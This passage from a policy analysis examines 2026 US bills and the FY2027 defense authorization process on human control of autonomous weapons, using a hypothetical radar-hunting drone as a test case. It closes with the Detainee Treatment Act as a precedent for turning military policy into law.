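| The commander has only authorized attacks on "any air-defense radar" | Probably not attack, though the wording is open to dispute |

In the third case, an operator who watches without objecting has not selected anything. A crew that wanted the drone to finish its attack under jamming would have to designate the radar while the link still worked. That designation would give investigators a definite act to look for, and most of the 2026 bills do not provide one.

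The last case is uncertain because Schiff added words to the 2012 rule. That rule prohibited attacks on individual targets and specific groups that no operator had selected. The HALO Act adds "general classes or specific types of targets." He probably meant to close a loophole, but the addition suggests that an operator can select a whole class. If so, a commander who selected all air-defense radars before launch might have selected every radar the drone later found, and the rule would hardly restrict the drone.

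The stricter reading is better because the Act lists individual targets separately, and a radar that nobody knew about is an individual target that nobody selected. The Act's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon also treats selection as choosing individual targets or specific groups. Still, a drafter could remove the doubt by adding a sentence saying that selecting a type of target does not count as selecting every target of that type.

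The Act also does not define "degraded," so it is unclear whether a link that delivers one blurred picture every 10 seconds would trigger the rule. It is also unclear whether communications are "lost" when a crew switches off the radio on purpose so that the enemy cannot trace the signal. A separate provision may cover deliberate silence, at least for weapons that use AI, because it requires them to report their status to operators "in real time or near-real time," which a drone that transmits nothing cannot do. Taken literally, though, the same provision would also rule out AI-guided missiles that have no data link, even when a pilot has chosen the target.

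### The objection from jamming

Jamming is one of the main reasons militaries want autonomous weapons. An enemy who knows that American drones must break off when they lose contact can defend against them simply by jamming their links. The problem is worse when the target is a mobile radar. Scouts might find a radar at noon, but by the time the drone arrives, the radar has moved several kilometers and jammers have cut the drone's link. Under the HALO Act, the drone could attack only if it established that it had found the same radar again. If it couldn't, the Air Force might have to send pilots against a working air-defense system.

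In the war in Ukraine, both armies jam drones heavily, and by 2025 both had adopted ways to attack without a radio link. One is to steer the drone through a thin fiber-optic cable that unwinds behind it. Another is to install software that keeps following a target once the pilot has marked it on a screen, so the drone can finish its dive if the video feed cuts out.

The HALO Act would allow both methods. A pilot who marks a target has selected it, so the software may keep homing in on it. The Act also exempts manually guided munitions, such as wire-guided ones, and that exemption would plausibly cover a drone on a fiber-optic cable. Much of the Ukrainian experience is therefore evidence for weapons that Schiff's bill would permit.

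Russia's V2U is a better example for the bill's opponents, because it can reportedly find and attack targets on its own, without radio contact. Its deployment in 2025 shows that Russia wanted such a weapon, but not how often it hits what its crews intend or how it behaves near civilians.

Supporters of the rule can also point out that an air-defense radar has to transmit to be useful, so satellites or aircraft can often locate it before a drone takes off, and an operator can then designate it as a target. A drone is most dangerous when it has lost contact, because no one can call off its attack if it has mistaken an airport's radar for a military one or if a ceasefire began 10 minutes ago. Enemies who jam a drone's radio may also feed it false navigation signals.

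These replies are convincing for drones that need only a minute or so of independence at the end of an attack, but less so for a long search far behind enemy lines, where a cable cannot reach and the targets keep moving. The rule would create a real military disadvantage there, and because the Act has no waiver, only a new law could relax it. Congress could reduce that disadvantage with a narrow exception for attacks on military equipment in areas that a commander has confirmed are empty of civilians. The radar-hunting drone might qualify for this exception over open desert, but not in a square that contains an airport.

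The Senate Armed Services Committee has so far mostly followed the Coons-Reed text rather than Schiff's approach, according to Arms Control Today.

### Human command responsibility in the House bill

On July 16, Beyer introduced the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*, H.R. 9729 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), with Tom Barrett, a Michigan Republican, and two other Democrats, Sara Jacobs of California and Valerie Foushee of North Carolina. Barrett had already tried to amend the House's defense bill. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would have prohibited using AI in offensive lethal force by autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment," but it let the secretary waive the ban, which the new bill does not. The amendment never reached a vote on the House floor, according to Barrett's office (*Barrett,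 Beyer, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Bill To Require Human Oversight*, 2026).

The central requirement of the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act is that any use of force involving an autonomous weapon or an "artificial intelligence-enabled system" be "subject to human command responsibility." The bill defines neither phrase. "Artificial intelligence-enabled system" is broad enough to cover a strike by a crewed bomber if AI helped choose the target, so the House bill could apply to many more attacks than the HALO Act.

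"Command responsibility" has an established legal meaning, namely a commander's liability for crimes by subordinates. The sponsors may have meant that, or simply that someone in the chain of command must answer for the attack. Most of the practical meaning would come from three procedures that the secretary must establish:

- identifying each person responsible for authorizing, supervising and terminating the use of force;
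- ensuring "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any decision to use a system for an intentionally lethal purpose;
- for the first five years, making a commander or operator verify any target of the system.

Naming people by function improves on the HALO Act's search for the highest-ranking officer. For the radar-hunting drone, the record might name the colonel who ordered the launch and the sergeant who watched the screen. The procedures would also have to name someone responsible for terminating the attack, but nobody could stop it if the drone were jammed. A commander who honestly acknowledged this in the record might hesitate to launch.

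The second procedure is weaker than the bill's sponsors suggest. Beyer said the bill would ensure that a human decision-maker "always remains in the loop," and Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) said it would ensure that humans make the final decision when the military uses lethal force. But the word "or" means that oversight alone is enough. The requirement also applies to the decision to use the system, not to the choice of each target, and that decision could be the launch. The department could also argue that destroying a radar is not an "intentionally lethal purpose," even if its crew is likely to die.

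The secretary would write the procedures, and the bill sets no deadline for them. Within a year, the department would have to describe them to the armed services committees and report how far they had prevented or delayed the use of force, but not how many mistaken attacks they had prevented. Congress would therefore learn about the law's drawbacks but not its benefits, and the department has an interest in emphasizing the drawbacks.

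The drafters also numbered the new provision section 130g of title 10, which Congress used in December 2025 for the duty to report waivers. The duplicate number is easy to correct, but it suggests that the sponsors did not closely coordinate the two rules.

### Judgment before launch or at the last second

*Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) objects to a strict reading of the House bill. Eric Wesley, a retired lieutenant general and former deputy commander of Army Futures Command, wrote the article with Aaron Poynton, who runs a defense technology company. They warn that a rigid requirement for real-time approval could kill more civilians, lead to American deaths and weaken deterrence, though they accept that the bill's wording does not impose one.

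They describe a commander who sends an autonomous weapon against enemy armored vehicles for one hour, after setting its boundaries, the permitted targets, the confidence it needs before firing and the conditions for aborting. They then imagine an operator who has been awake for 18 hours and has a few seconds to confirm what the machine has found. The commander may have exercised more judgment than the operator who clicks "approve." This is a good argument against treating a hurried click as proof of human control. But an operator with a clear picture and two minutes to study it could catch a mistake that the commander had no way to foresee.

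Wesley and Poynton also compare the accuracy of soldiers and algorithms, citing General John Murray, a former head of Army Futures Command. He recalled that a soldier could be considered ready as a tank gunner after correctly identifying 80 percent of the vehicles on flash cards, while experimental algorithms had reached about 98.8 percent on recognition tasks. Neither number comes from combat, where an enemy hides and disguises vehicles. Early versions of the Pentagon's Maven software did much worse than human analysts at finding tanks. Identifying a tank correctly is also not enough to decide whether to attack it while a bus is passing.

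Under the critics' own proposal, commanders would authorize the mission and the type of target, set the mission's limits, keep an audit trail and "retain the ability to supervise and terminate operations." Human review would be strictest for weapons that target people or operate in populated areas, and looser for attacks on clearly defined military equipment in a bounded area. The radar-hunting drone over open desert fits the looser category. But if jamming cut its link, its commander could not supervise it or stop it, so even the critics' standard would seem to require the drone to break off, unless they would accept a preset abort rule.

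### More than missile defense

The bill's House text exempts missile defense systems, as Axios reported, but it also exempts every other defense system whose purpose is to "intercept, deflect, or engage" missiles, munitions "or other weapons" that an enemy uses against the United States or its forces. A gun that shoots down drones over an American base would clearly qualify.

The phrase "other weapons" could cover much more. An enemy tank firing at American troops is a weapon in use against them, and so, arguably, is the radar that guides missiles toward American aircraft. The department might call the radar-hunting drone a defense system on that basis. A court would probably reject that reading, since the list begins with missiles and munitions and the first two verbs describe stopping something in flight. But "engage" is a general word. Congress could avoid the argument by limiting the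 exemption to incoming weapons.

An exempt system is not subject to any of the three procedures, including the duty to identify who is responsible. Missile defense is exempt from approval because a crew may have only seconds to act, but that reason doesn't apply to naming the officer in charge of the battery, which the military could do days in advance. The names would matter if something went wrong, as when Patriot missile batteries fired on allied aircraft in Iraq in 2003. The HALO Act's exemption for defense against incoming weapons is narrower because it applies only when death or serious injury is not a reasonably foreseeable result.

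### Confirming a target when AI is everywhere

The bill would require the commander or operator to verify "any target" of an autonomous or AI-enabled system, including one that a person proposed, with "a secondary source or data that is not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence." Information that AI has processed is acceptable as long as something else contributed to it. Axios also reported that commanders would have to verify AI-generated targets with a "non-AI source" for five years, but that description covers fewer targets than the bill does and sets a stricter standard for the source.

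A reader could even take "not exclusively generated" to describe only "data." Any secondary source would then meet the requirement, including a second AI program. The sponsors surely did not intend this, but a comma or a repeated phrase would rule it out.

A rule that truly required a non-AI source would be hard to follow. Just Security reports that the military has used AI in targeting through Maven since at least 2019. In June 2026, a Pentagon official said in a court filing that a version of the chatbot Grok had contributed to Maven's work during strikes on 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. Software may also choose which satellite images an analyst sees, translate an intercepted call or flag an unusual radar signal. If all of that counted as AI, a commander might have no second source except a scout on the ground.

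The bill's looser wording avoids that problem but may allow almost anything. Suppose AI finds a radar in a satellite photograph, an analyst writes a report based on that result, and the commander uses the report to confirm the target. A person wrote the report, so AI did not exclusively generate it. But the report contains no new information, and if the software mistook an airport's radar for a military one, the report repeats the mistake.

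Checking one source against another catches fewer mistakes when both are likely to be wrong for the same reason, but such a check could still comply with the House bill. Suppose AI proposes 1,000 targets and 100 are wrong. If a separate check catches 90 percent of the mistakes, 10 bad targets remain. But if the check relies on the same faulty information for 80 of the 100, it will miss all of those and perhaps two of the other 20, leaving 82 bad targets.

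The bill also doesn't require the second source to be recent, so an old hand-drawn map would count. Just Security describes reports that commanders ignored warnings about outdated intelligence before a strike that hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. A check against an equally outdated source would not have helped. No one has publicly blamed AI for that strike, and the Pentagon has not published a completed investigation.

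A better rule would require a human analyst to examine original evidence, such as the photograph itself or the recorded radar signal, from a different sensor than the one used to identify the target. It would also set a maximum age for that evidence. Ideally, the analyst would reach a conclusion before seeing the AI's answer, since people who know what the software found may simply agree with it.

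That would take time, but it would be possible. The United States reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 campaign against Iran. If each check took 20 minutes, 1,000 checks would take about 333 hours, which would require 14 analysts on duty around the clock. Finding separate evidence for each target would probably be harder than finding the analysts. The rule would affect commanders most when that evidence was unavailable, because the military would have to wait or leave the target alone.

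For the radar-hunting drone, the temporary duty might matter more than the permanent ones. While the link works, an operator could compare the radar signal with a picture from the drone's camera. The picture would probably count because AI did not generate it, even though it comes from the same drone. Once the enemy jams the link, nobody can verify a radar that the drone has just found. The five-year rule would then prohibit the attack, much as the HALO Act would, unless the department persuaded a court that it was enough to confirm that there were enemy radars somewhere in the square.

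The duty would end five years after enactment, even if AI had not become more reliable. The sponsors may expect that it will be by then, but the bill does not require anyone to find out. Once the duty ended, a commander's decision to launch could satisfy the remaining requirements, and the drone could again attack radars that no person had checked.

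## The defense authorization bill for 2027

On June 10, 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defense bill that combined much of the Coons-Reed text with a standard from Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat on the committee. Kelly had set it out six days earlier in S. 4682, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that he added a provision to keep lethal force under human authority. The House Armed Services Committee had already approved a draft that left far more to the Pentagon's discretion.

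### Ultimate human responsibility

Kelly's bill defines ultimate human responsibility as a commander's or operator's ability to exercise "informed human agency." The person must be able to understand the circumstances in which the weapon operates, "supervise, intervene in, or terminate" its use of force, and ensure that it complies with the law and the rules of engagement.

The definition describes an ability, so a weapon could meet it on a mission in which nobody used that ability. The word "or" may weaken it further, since the department might argue that an operator who can watch a drone but not stop it is still able to supervise. But the bill goes beyond the directive in one respect. The directive requires a design that allows human judgment, while Kelly would require that a weapon be both "designed and employed" to enable ultimate human responsibility. A commander who sent a well-designed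 drone into an area where jamming was certain to cut its link might break the rule on how a weapon is employed.

The secretary of defense would have to ensure that each autonomous weapon, "to the maximum extent practicable":

- lets operators supervise it during a mission;
- lets commanders or operators intervene in or end its use of force;
- has fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control under jamming, false signals or other attack;
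- gives operators enough information about its status and "decision logic" to control it;
- keeps records of target selection, decision logic and operators' actions;
- operates within the law, the rules of engagement and department policy.

The first three requirements apply only "when appropriate given system design." This is nearly circular, because the design they are meant to regulate also determines whether they apply. If engineers leave out a data link to make a drone cheaper or harder to detect, the department can argue that supervision is not appropriate for that drone. The bill's wording supports that argument, but it also supports a reviewer who replies that "appropriate" calls for an independent judgment about whether the engineers should have included the link.

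Some qualification is reasonable, because nobody has time to intervene when an interceptor hits an incoming missile four seconds after launch. But a separate clause in the bill already protects weapons that intercept incoming threats under human supervision, so Congress could delete the broader phrase or limit it to attacks too brief for a person to stop.

Kelly's bill would also require rigorous training for commanders and operators, with regular tests of how well they identify targets without the software. Operators who have relied on a drone for two years to recognize radars may no longer be able to do it themselves when the software fails. The bill would let operators report doubts about a weapon's reliability or its controls without fear of reprisal.

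The strictest provision concerns weapons that can select and engage targets without human supervision. The department could not field one unless the director of operational test and evaluation, who oversees realistic testing of weapons, certified that it allowed ultimate human responsibility and met the department's reliability standards. An independent team would first have to try to defeat the weapon with jamming, false signals and other attacks. Within 18 months, the director would also have to publish testing standards with benchmarks, which would address Just Security's complaint that the Coons-Reed bill had none. Kelly's bill contains no waiver.

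### The radar-hunting drone under Kelly's bill

The radar-hunting drone would need the testing director's certificate because it can attack without supervision once it loses its link to its operator. While the link works, the operator can watch the drone and abort an attack, so this part of the decision would be easy.

A mechanism for manual control under jamming is almost impossible to build into a radio-controlled drone, because the operator's commands travel over the same link that the enemy is jamming. A fiber-optic cable would preserve manual control on short flights. On longer ones, engineers could make the drone break off its attack or fly home, which is a fail-safe but not manual control.

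Under Kelly's bill, a strict director could refuse to certify any version that kept attacking after losing contact, while a lenient one could decide that supervision was not appropriate for a drone designed to search under jamming. Either way, the bill would make an official outside the weapon's development program responsible for the choice.

The bill defines the use of force as kinetic force of any kind, lethal or not, so its requirements would apply even if the drone attacked an unattended radar. The certificate also depends on retesting after any significant software update. If engineers retrained the drone to recognize a new enemy radar, testers would have to check it again, but the bill does not specify whether crews could keep flying the old version in the meantime.

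### What the Senate committee changed

Section 1647 of the committee's draft, *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would put most of the Coons-Reed rules and Kelly's design requirements into title 10. Section 1653 also concerns human oversight of the use of force, so section 1647 may not contain all of the committee's requirements on the subject.

The committee made several changes to the Coons-Reed rules.

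| Subject | Coons-Reed bill | Section 1647 |
|---|---|---|
| General policy | "Continuous and rigorous human oversight" | "Appropriate human oversight" |
| Who reviews a weapon | Under secretary for research and engineering | The same official or anyone the secretary designates, in consultation with the vice chairman at both stages |
| Effect of putting a weapon in Level 2 | None | The full list of testing requirements applies |
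| Waiver of the updated legal review | Allowed | None |
| Unsupervised weapons that the secretary finds safer | Exempt unless a defense committee objects | No exemption |
| Weapons that home in on one target a person has designated | No separate exemption | Exempt if the weapon does not choose among potential targets |

Some of these changes fix defects. Removing the exemption for unsupervised weapons also removes the committee veto, which was very likely unconstitutional. Removing the legal waiver also removes an apparent drafting mistake that allowed only waivers of more than a year. The danger levels now have a practical effect, but it is small because almost any weapon with an explosive would be in Level 2.

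The change in reviewers is more worrying because the secretary could assign the review to an official of any rank, including one whose office was developing the weapon. The directive's review by three senior officials would continue alongside the new one, but only as long as the department kept it.

The committee may also have weakened the Coons-Reed duties by adding Kelly's language to them. Section 1647 keeps the duty to "consistently monitor" deployed autonomous weapons that use AI, and it still requires that operators have a way to switch them off. Neither duty has an exception for a weapon's design. But the design requirements taken from Kelly's bill, later in the section, call for supervision only "when appropriate given system design." The department could argue that these more detailed provisions show what Congress meant by monitoring. A critic could reply that a weapon must satisfy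 both sets of rules. The critic's reading would require the radar-hunting drone to break off when it lost contact, while the department's might allow it to continue.

The committee added a comma that could broaden a qualification in Kelly's definition. In Kelly's text, "when appropriate given system design" directly follows "guaranteeing human responsibility" and might qualify only those words. Courts often read a phrase set off by a comma as applying to everything before it, which here would include the ability to supervise, intervene or terminate. The committee did strengthen one design requirement, under which people must be able to intervene "at all stages" of a mission, but the same qualification follows it.

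Section 1647 omits the certificate that Kelly proposed requiring from the testing director. The director would have to ensure that weapons went through realistic tests, but someone else would verify the weapons for fielding. The section also omits Kelly's public testing standards and his proposed office for preventing and responding to civilian harm. Just Security argued in July that important gaps remained in Congress's efforts to protect civilians from military AI. An office with authority over planning and investigations could have addressed some of those gaps.

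The drafters also copied a cross-reference that no longer fits, an error Congress could correct by changing one letter. In both texts, a weapon's records must allow reviewers to check compliance with "subsection (a)." In Kelly's bill, that subsection contains the duty to enable ultimate human responsibility, but in section 1647 it contains the general policy of maximizing autonomy with appropriate human oversight. Read literally, section 1647 would require records showing whether the department followed this broad policy, not whether an operator could intervene in a particular attack.

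### Designating a class of targets

Section 1647 defines an autonomous weapon much as the Pentagon does, except that a weapon does not count as autonomous solely because it uses "autonomous terminal guidance to acquire and track a target class" that an operator designated before or at launch.

This exclusion could take the radar-hunting drone out of the rules for autonomous weapons. Before the drone takes off, the commander designates a class of targets, air-defense radars. If that is enough for the exclusion to apply, section 1647 would not require anyone to monitor the drone, even though the drone would select which radar to destroy.

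There are good arguments for a narrower reading. Terminal guidance normally means steering in the last part of a flight, while the drone might search for most of an hour. The word "solely" also suggests that a weapon with other autonomous functions remains covered. The section separately exempts terminal guidance toward a target that a person has "individually designated," provided the weapon does not discriminate among potential targets. That exemption would add almost nothing if designating a whole class were enough, and courts try to avoid readings that make a provision redundant.

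But the department would interpret the definition long before a court did. A program office that wanted to avoid a review could describe the hour-long search as an extended form of terminal guidance. Congress could prevent this by replacing "target class" with "individual target," or by stating that the exclusion does not cover weapons that search an area and choose among the targets they find.

The drone's software might still need verification. Section 1647 also covers AI that supports "the acquisition of a target" in a lethal attack, and a program that recognizes radar signals fits that description. The department could then have to review the recognition program while treating the drone that carries it as an ordinary guided weapon.

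Section 1547 of the same bill could reduce the need to designate a whole class. It would order the department to send electronic intelligence on high-value enemy systems directly to command posts and weapons in Europe and the Indo-Pacific. Within 120 days of enactment, the department would have to demonstrate at least one "kill chain," the process from detecting a target to attacking it. A commander who received a particular radar's position in time could designate that radar before launch, which would make the drone semi-autonomous. However, the section describes the process as "highly automated" and does not require a person to designate each target.

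### Software that supports a decision to attack

Another clause limits section 1647 to lethal autonomous weapons and AI used in lethal targeting. It expressly includes software that supports validating a target or deciding to engage it. This largely settles a doubt about the Coons-Reed bill, which seemed to cover decision-support systems in one provision and exempt them in another. The exemption for "systems that are not weapon systems" is still in the text, but a court would probably give more weight to the clause that specifically describes this software.

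The same clause may undermine the ban on using AI to monitor people in the United States without a proper legal basis. The clause exempts all other systems from "the requirements of this section." Surveillance software is not a lethal weapon and usually plays no part in lethal targeting, so the department could argue that the ban does not cover it. Schiff's HALO Act has a similar flaw. Congress could avoid this flaw by applying the clause only to the rules on weapons reviews and design.

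The committee also defined a "decision to engage", although it hardly used the definition. The term means a human official's determination to authorize force against a validated target. Validation means confirming that the target meets the legal criteria for attack, including its identity and status. The definition is useful because an investigator could look for evidence of such a decision, including who made it, when, and what that person knew about the target.

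But section 1647 uses the term only to describe which software it covers, and does not require a human official to make such a decision before each attack. Congress could add that requirement in one sentence, which would come close to the rule that Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies requested in June. The radar-hunting drone could then attack only radars that a person had validated and authorized it to destroy. Once jamming cut its link, it could not attack any newly found radar.

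Section 1649 of the committee's bill orders a study of how AI affects military skills, including whether people become too confident in the software's answers and how well they perform when it is unavailable. The first report would be due one year after enactment. Its findings could help Congress judge whether requiring an operator's approval is likely to catch the software's mistakes.

### The directive's waiver and the clause on crises

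Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Senate text does not directly address the waiver in Directive 3000.09. They say this leaves it unclear whether the deputy secretary could still use the waiver if section 1647 became law.

The deputy secretary could probably still waive the directive's review, but the waiver would accomplish less because a Pentagon policy cannot override a statute. The radar-hunting drone, for example, would still need the verification that section 1647 requires. The 2025 law requiring notice of waivers does not authorize anyone to waive section 1647, although the department could point out that Congress assumed officials would keep granting waivers when it passed that law.

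The department has a better argument in section 1647 itself. Under one of its final clauses, nothing in the section may be read as "preventing the rapid development and deployment" of military systems that rely on AI in a "national security crisis," conflict or war. Officials could claim that this lets them skip the review whenever it would delay a weapon they urgently need.

A critic would answer that a review delays deployment without preventing it, and that a clause about interpretation does not cancel the specific duties that come before it. If it did, the section would not apply in the situations for which the military builds weapons. The critic's reading is more convincing, because Congress is unlikely to write pages of rules on using weapons and intend them to apply only in peacetime. Still, the department could cite the clause, and a court might never hear the case.

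If the department's reading prevailed, the clause would be easier to use than the directive's waiver because it does not require a decision by the deputy secretary or notice to Congress. For example, if the deputy secretary waived the drone's review on March 1, 2028, at the start of a war, the defense committees would have to receive notice by March 31. If officials relied on the crisis clause instead, the committees might learn nothing until the annual report due on January 31, 2029, and section 1647 does not specify what that report must contain.

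Congress could replace the clause with a narrow emergency power. For example, the deputy secretary could be allowed to postpone verification for 180 days, but would have to give written reasons and notify Congress within a week. The duties to monitor weapons and keep records would still apply. This would let the military respond quickly and make clear which official took the risk.

The same clause describes the section as "temporary in nature" until the technology matures enough to need less direct oversight. It sets no end date and does not specify who decides when the technology is mature enough. The rules would remain law until Congress repealed them, but an official could cite the clause to justify relaxing them in practice. The sunset clause that Basumallik and colleagues suggest would be clearer, because it would make Congress decide by a fixed date whether the rules were still necessary.

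### The House committee's approach

The House Armed Services Committee approved its bill, H.R. 8800, late on June 4. Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) described politically charged debates on subjects including the Iran war. The committee's draft would give the department one year after enactment to update its policy on autonomous weapons, including Directive 3000.09.

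According to Basumallik and colleagues, the updated policy would have to "preserve existing human command responsibility" when the military uses force with autonomous or AI-enabled systems, and include procedures for identifying who is responsible for authorizing, supervising and terminating that force. Beyer's bill, introduced in July, uses much of the same language but adds duties such as the temporary requirement to verify targets.

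The word "existing" suggests that the committee wanted to protect current lines of responsibility rather than create a new standard for human control. The department would write the procedures and could decide that an order to launch authorized every attack that followed. As under Beyer's bill, the department would have to name someone responsible for ending an attack, even if jamming had cut the drone's link and nobody could stop it.

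The House approach keeps the flexibility of a departmental policy, since officials who know the weapons would write the detailed rules. But Congress would be relying on the department to restrict itself, and the president had already ordered a faster revision in his June memorandum. If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, the House deadline would fall almost 16 months after the president's.

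The House provision would usefully require the department to identify the person responsible for each part of an attack. The Senate committee's section 1647 would require records of what operators did, but it would not require the department to name who was responsible. Negotiators could combine the two by adding those names to the Senate's records. An investigator who found that the drone had hit an airport's radar would then know whom to question as well as what the drone had detected.

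### The politics of the bill

The administration's position on section 1647 is unclear. The president's June memorandum shows that he wanted the directive updated, but not whether he would accept a statutory floor. *FY27 NDAA*, the House Armed Services Committee's summary of the House bill, describes the bill as carrying out President Trump's defense priorities and accelerating autonomous systems. That description applies to the bill as a whole and is not evidence that the White House preferred the House provision on command responsibility.

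The Senate Armed Services Committee also wanted more autonomous weapons. According to the committee's summary, its bill would let the department establish a combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems, as a way to encourage the department to adopt "the future of warfare." Defense Secretary Hegseth later proposed his own Autonomous Warfare Command.

*Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements and frustration between Congress and the Pentagon. The Senate bill limits travel money for several Pentagon offices, and two of its sections restrict it for the under secretary for research and engineering, whom section 1647 names to review autonomous weapons. Congress often withholds travel money to make officials deliver overdue reports or plans. Section 1647 has no such penalty if the department fails to review a weapon or submit its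 annual report.

Groups favoring regulation wanted safeguards in the defense bill but disagreed about how much the Senate draft would accomplish. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for robust rules on safety, ethics and legal obligations in the 2027 act. Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the committee's mandatory reviews, though it had asked for a person to approve each target. Basumallik and colleagues considered the Senate text much more detailed than the House version, with "an even more defined substantive floor," but warned that rigid rules could become outdated.

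That description is fair for the reviews, records and training, which give the department specific things to do. It is less convincing for human control during an attack, because the most important duties there depend on what level of judgment or weapon design is "appropriate," and the department would be the first to decide that.

### The negotiated text of December 8

On December 8, the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee, Republican Roger Wicker and Democrat Jack Reed, released a negotiated version of the defense bill. The committee described it as a product of its own draft and the bill that the House had passed. This suggests that negotiators worked from a draft that the full Senate had not passed, in which case the full Senate had never voted on section 1647.

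The negotiators put their agreement into a new bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), named after the chairman of the House committee. Its nine divisions also cover the State Department, intelligence agencies, water projects and forests, so legislators who cared mainly about one of those subjects would have to vote on it and the defense provisions together.

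It remains unclear whether the negotiated text kept, changed or dropped section 1647, section 1653 or the House provision on command responsibility. The Senate committee did not mention autonomous weapons in its announcement, but that is not evidence either way. Reed helped write the Coons-Reed bill and took part in releasing the agreement, but negotiators may still have dropped his provisions. They can remove even a prominent measure late in the process. In 2025, they dropped a proposal to override state AI laws shortly before Congress passed that year's defense bill.

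Some other sections of the negotiated bill do concern autonomy, including one on standards for autonomous weapons that protect against small drones and one on autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels. Both come from the parts about buying and developing equipment. Their inclusion shows that Congress continued to promote autonomous systems, but it has no bearing on the human oversight provisions.

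The final wording could matter as much as whether a provision survived. If negotiators kept section 1647 but broadened the exclusion for a "target class," the radar-hunting drone might be exempt from review. If they removed that exclusion and the phrase "when appropriate given system design," the drone would probably have to stop attacking when it lost contact. The House version would leave that decision to the department's new policy.

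The 2026 defense act created a steering committee on advanced AI under the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Whatever the 2027 bill contains, the committee must give Congress a strategy by January 31, 2027, that includes safeguards to "maintain appropriate human decision-making." The deputy secretary, who can waive the directive's weapons reviews, will therefore help recommend limits on the department's own use of AI.

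## Interrogation rules as a precedent for turning military policy into law

Like Directive 3000.09, the Army's interrogation manual was once a policy that the Pentagon could rewrite or set aside. Congress made it binding in December 2005, after photographs showed American soldiers abusing detainees at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. Ten years later, Congress extended the rule to the CIA and other agencies and restricted how the Pentagon could revise the manual.

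### The Detainee Treatment Act of 2005

Before the Act, senior officials could approve exceptions to the manual. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld did not need consent from outside the executive branch when he authorized methods for Guantánamo Bay in December 2002 that the manual did not list, including stress positions and the use of detainees' fear of dogs.

Senator John McCain, an Arizona Republican whom North Vietnamese captors had tortured, proposed to end that discretion. The Congressional Record for July 25, 2005, contains an early version of his amendment, with three other Republicans as cosponsors. The Senate approved the measure 90 to 9 that October, despite White House opposition.

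The *Detainee Treatment Act of 2005* (U.S. Congress, 2005) prohibits "any treatment or technique of interrogation not authorized by and listed in" the manual, so interrogators may use only the methods it lists. The rule protects everyone in the Defense Department's custody or effective control, except those held under criminal or immigration law. It applies to anyone who interrogates a protected person, including interrogators from outside the department (Suleman, 2006).

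The Act did not apply the manual to the CIA's own prisons. A separate section banned cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment throughout the government, but defined it by constitutional standards that lawyers could interpret differently. Orpett (2026) recalls in *9/11’s Legacy of Torture* that President George W. Bush acknowledged in 2006 that the CIA had used "an alternative set of procedures" and said the Justice Department had found the procedures lawful.

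The section on the manual has no waiver or penalty. It also doesn't specify an edition, so the department could change what the law required by publishing a new manual. The U.S. Army did so in September 2006, replacing the 1992 edition. *DoD Unveils Detainee Interrogation Policy* (Aftergood, 2006) reports that the new manual listed 19 techniques, three of them new. The manual explicitly banned waterboarding and mock executions, but advocates quoted in *Army interrogation manual still leaves opening for torture, advocates warn* (Army Times, 2021) said it also dropped some of the 1992 edition's prohibitions.

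The Pentagon had considered putting some techniques in a classified section of the manual. Human Rights Watch (2006) warned that this could create a separate regime for "enemy combatants" and seriously undermine McCain's law. Nothing in the Act required the manual to be public, and the department gave up the idea only after months of lobbying. The Los Angeles Times' *Army to Use Geneva Rules for Detainees* reported that the department also dropped other provisions when State Department officials and Republican senators objected. Political pressure therefore secured some of the limits that people might have expected the statute to impose.

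### President Bush's signing statement

A signing statement is a written comment that a president issues when signing a bill. It explains how the president wants officials to interpret the law, but it does not change the law itself.

In *Statement on Signing the Department of Defense, Emergency Supplemental Appropriations*, Bush (2005) wrote that the executive branch would interpret the rules on detainees consistently with his constitutional authority to supervise it and command the armed forces. He added that the Act gave private individuals no right to sue. Congress had put nearly identical rules in that year's defense authorization act, and Bush (2006) repeated the reservation when he signed it a week later.

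Van Bergen (2006), in *The Unitary Executive*, took this as a claim that the president could bypass the law he had just signed. FAS's *The Legal Significance of Presidential Signing Statements* says, a little more cautiously, that the statement implied he could disregard the prohibition. The statement names no forbidden method that Bush intended to use. But an official who wanted to depart from the manual could have cited it, and if the program was secret, Congress might not have known there was anything to challenge.

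Bush's comments on other parts of the same bill are just as relevant to weapons. Several sections required the department to notify congressional committees before it started certain programs. Bush wrote that in wartime the president might have to act promptly and protect sensitive information, so the executive branch would read those sections in line with the president's constitutional powers. He treated two limits on changing command relationships within the armed forces as "advisory."

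A president could sign a law on human oversight of weapons and make the same reservations about its waiver notices or its limits on launches. Congress can't prevent that, but it could require the defense secretary to report whenever the department declined to apply the law on constitutional grounds, so that the department could not routinely act on a general reservation without disclosing it.

### Extending the rule to other agencies

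Congress first tried to apply the manual to the CIA in a bill that Bush vetoed on March 8, 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Interrogation of Detainees*. President Barack Obama imposed the rule by executive order on January 22, 2009. His order revoked one that Bush had issued in 2007, and a later president could have revoked Obama's in the same way.

Section 1045 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2016 removed that possibility. The section, which appears in the U.S. Code chapter *Detainee Treatment* (2017), covers anyone whom any part of the US government holds in an armed conflict. It exempts the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and other federal law enforcement agencies, which have their own rules. Agencies must also notify the International Committee of the Red Cross of detainees and give it prompt access to them.

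| | Before 2005 | Detainee Treatment Act, 2005 | Section 1045, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
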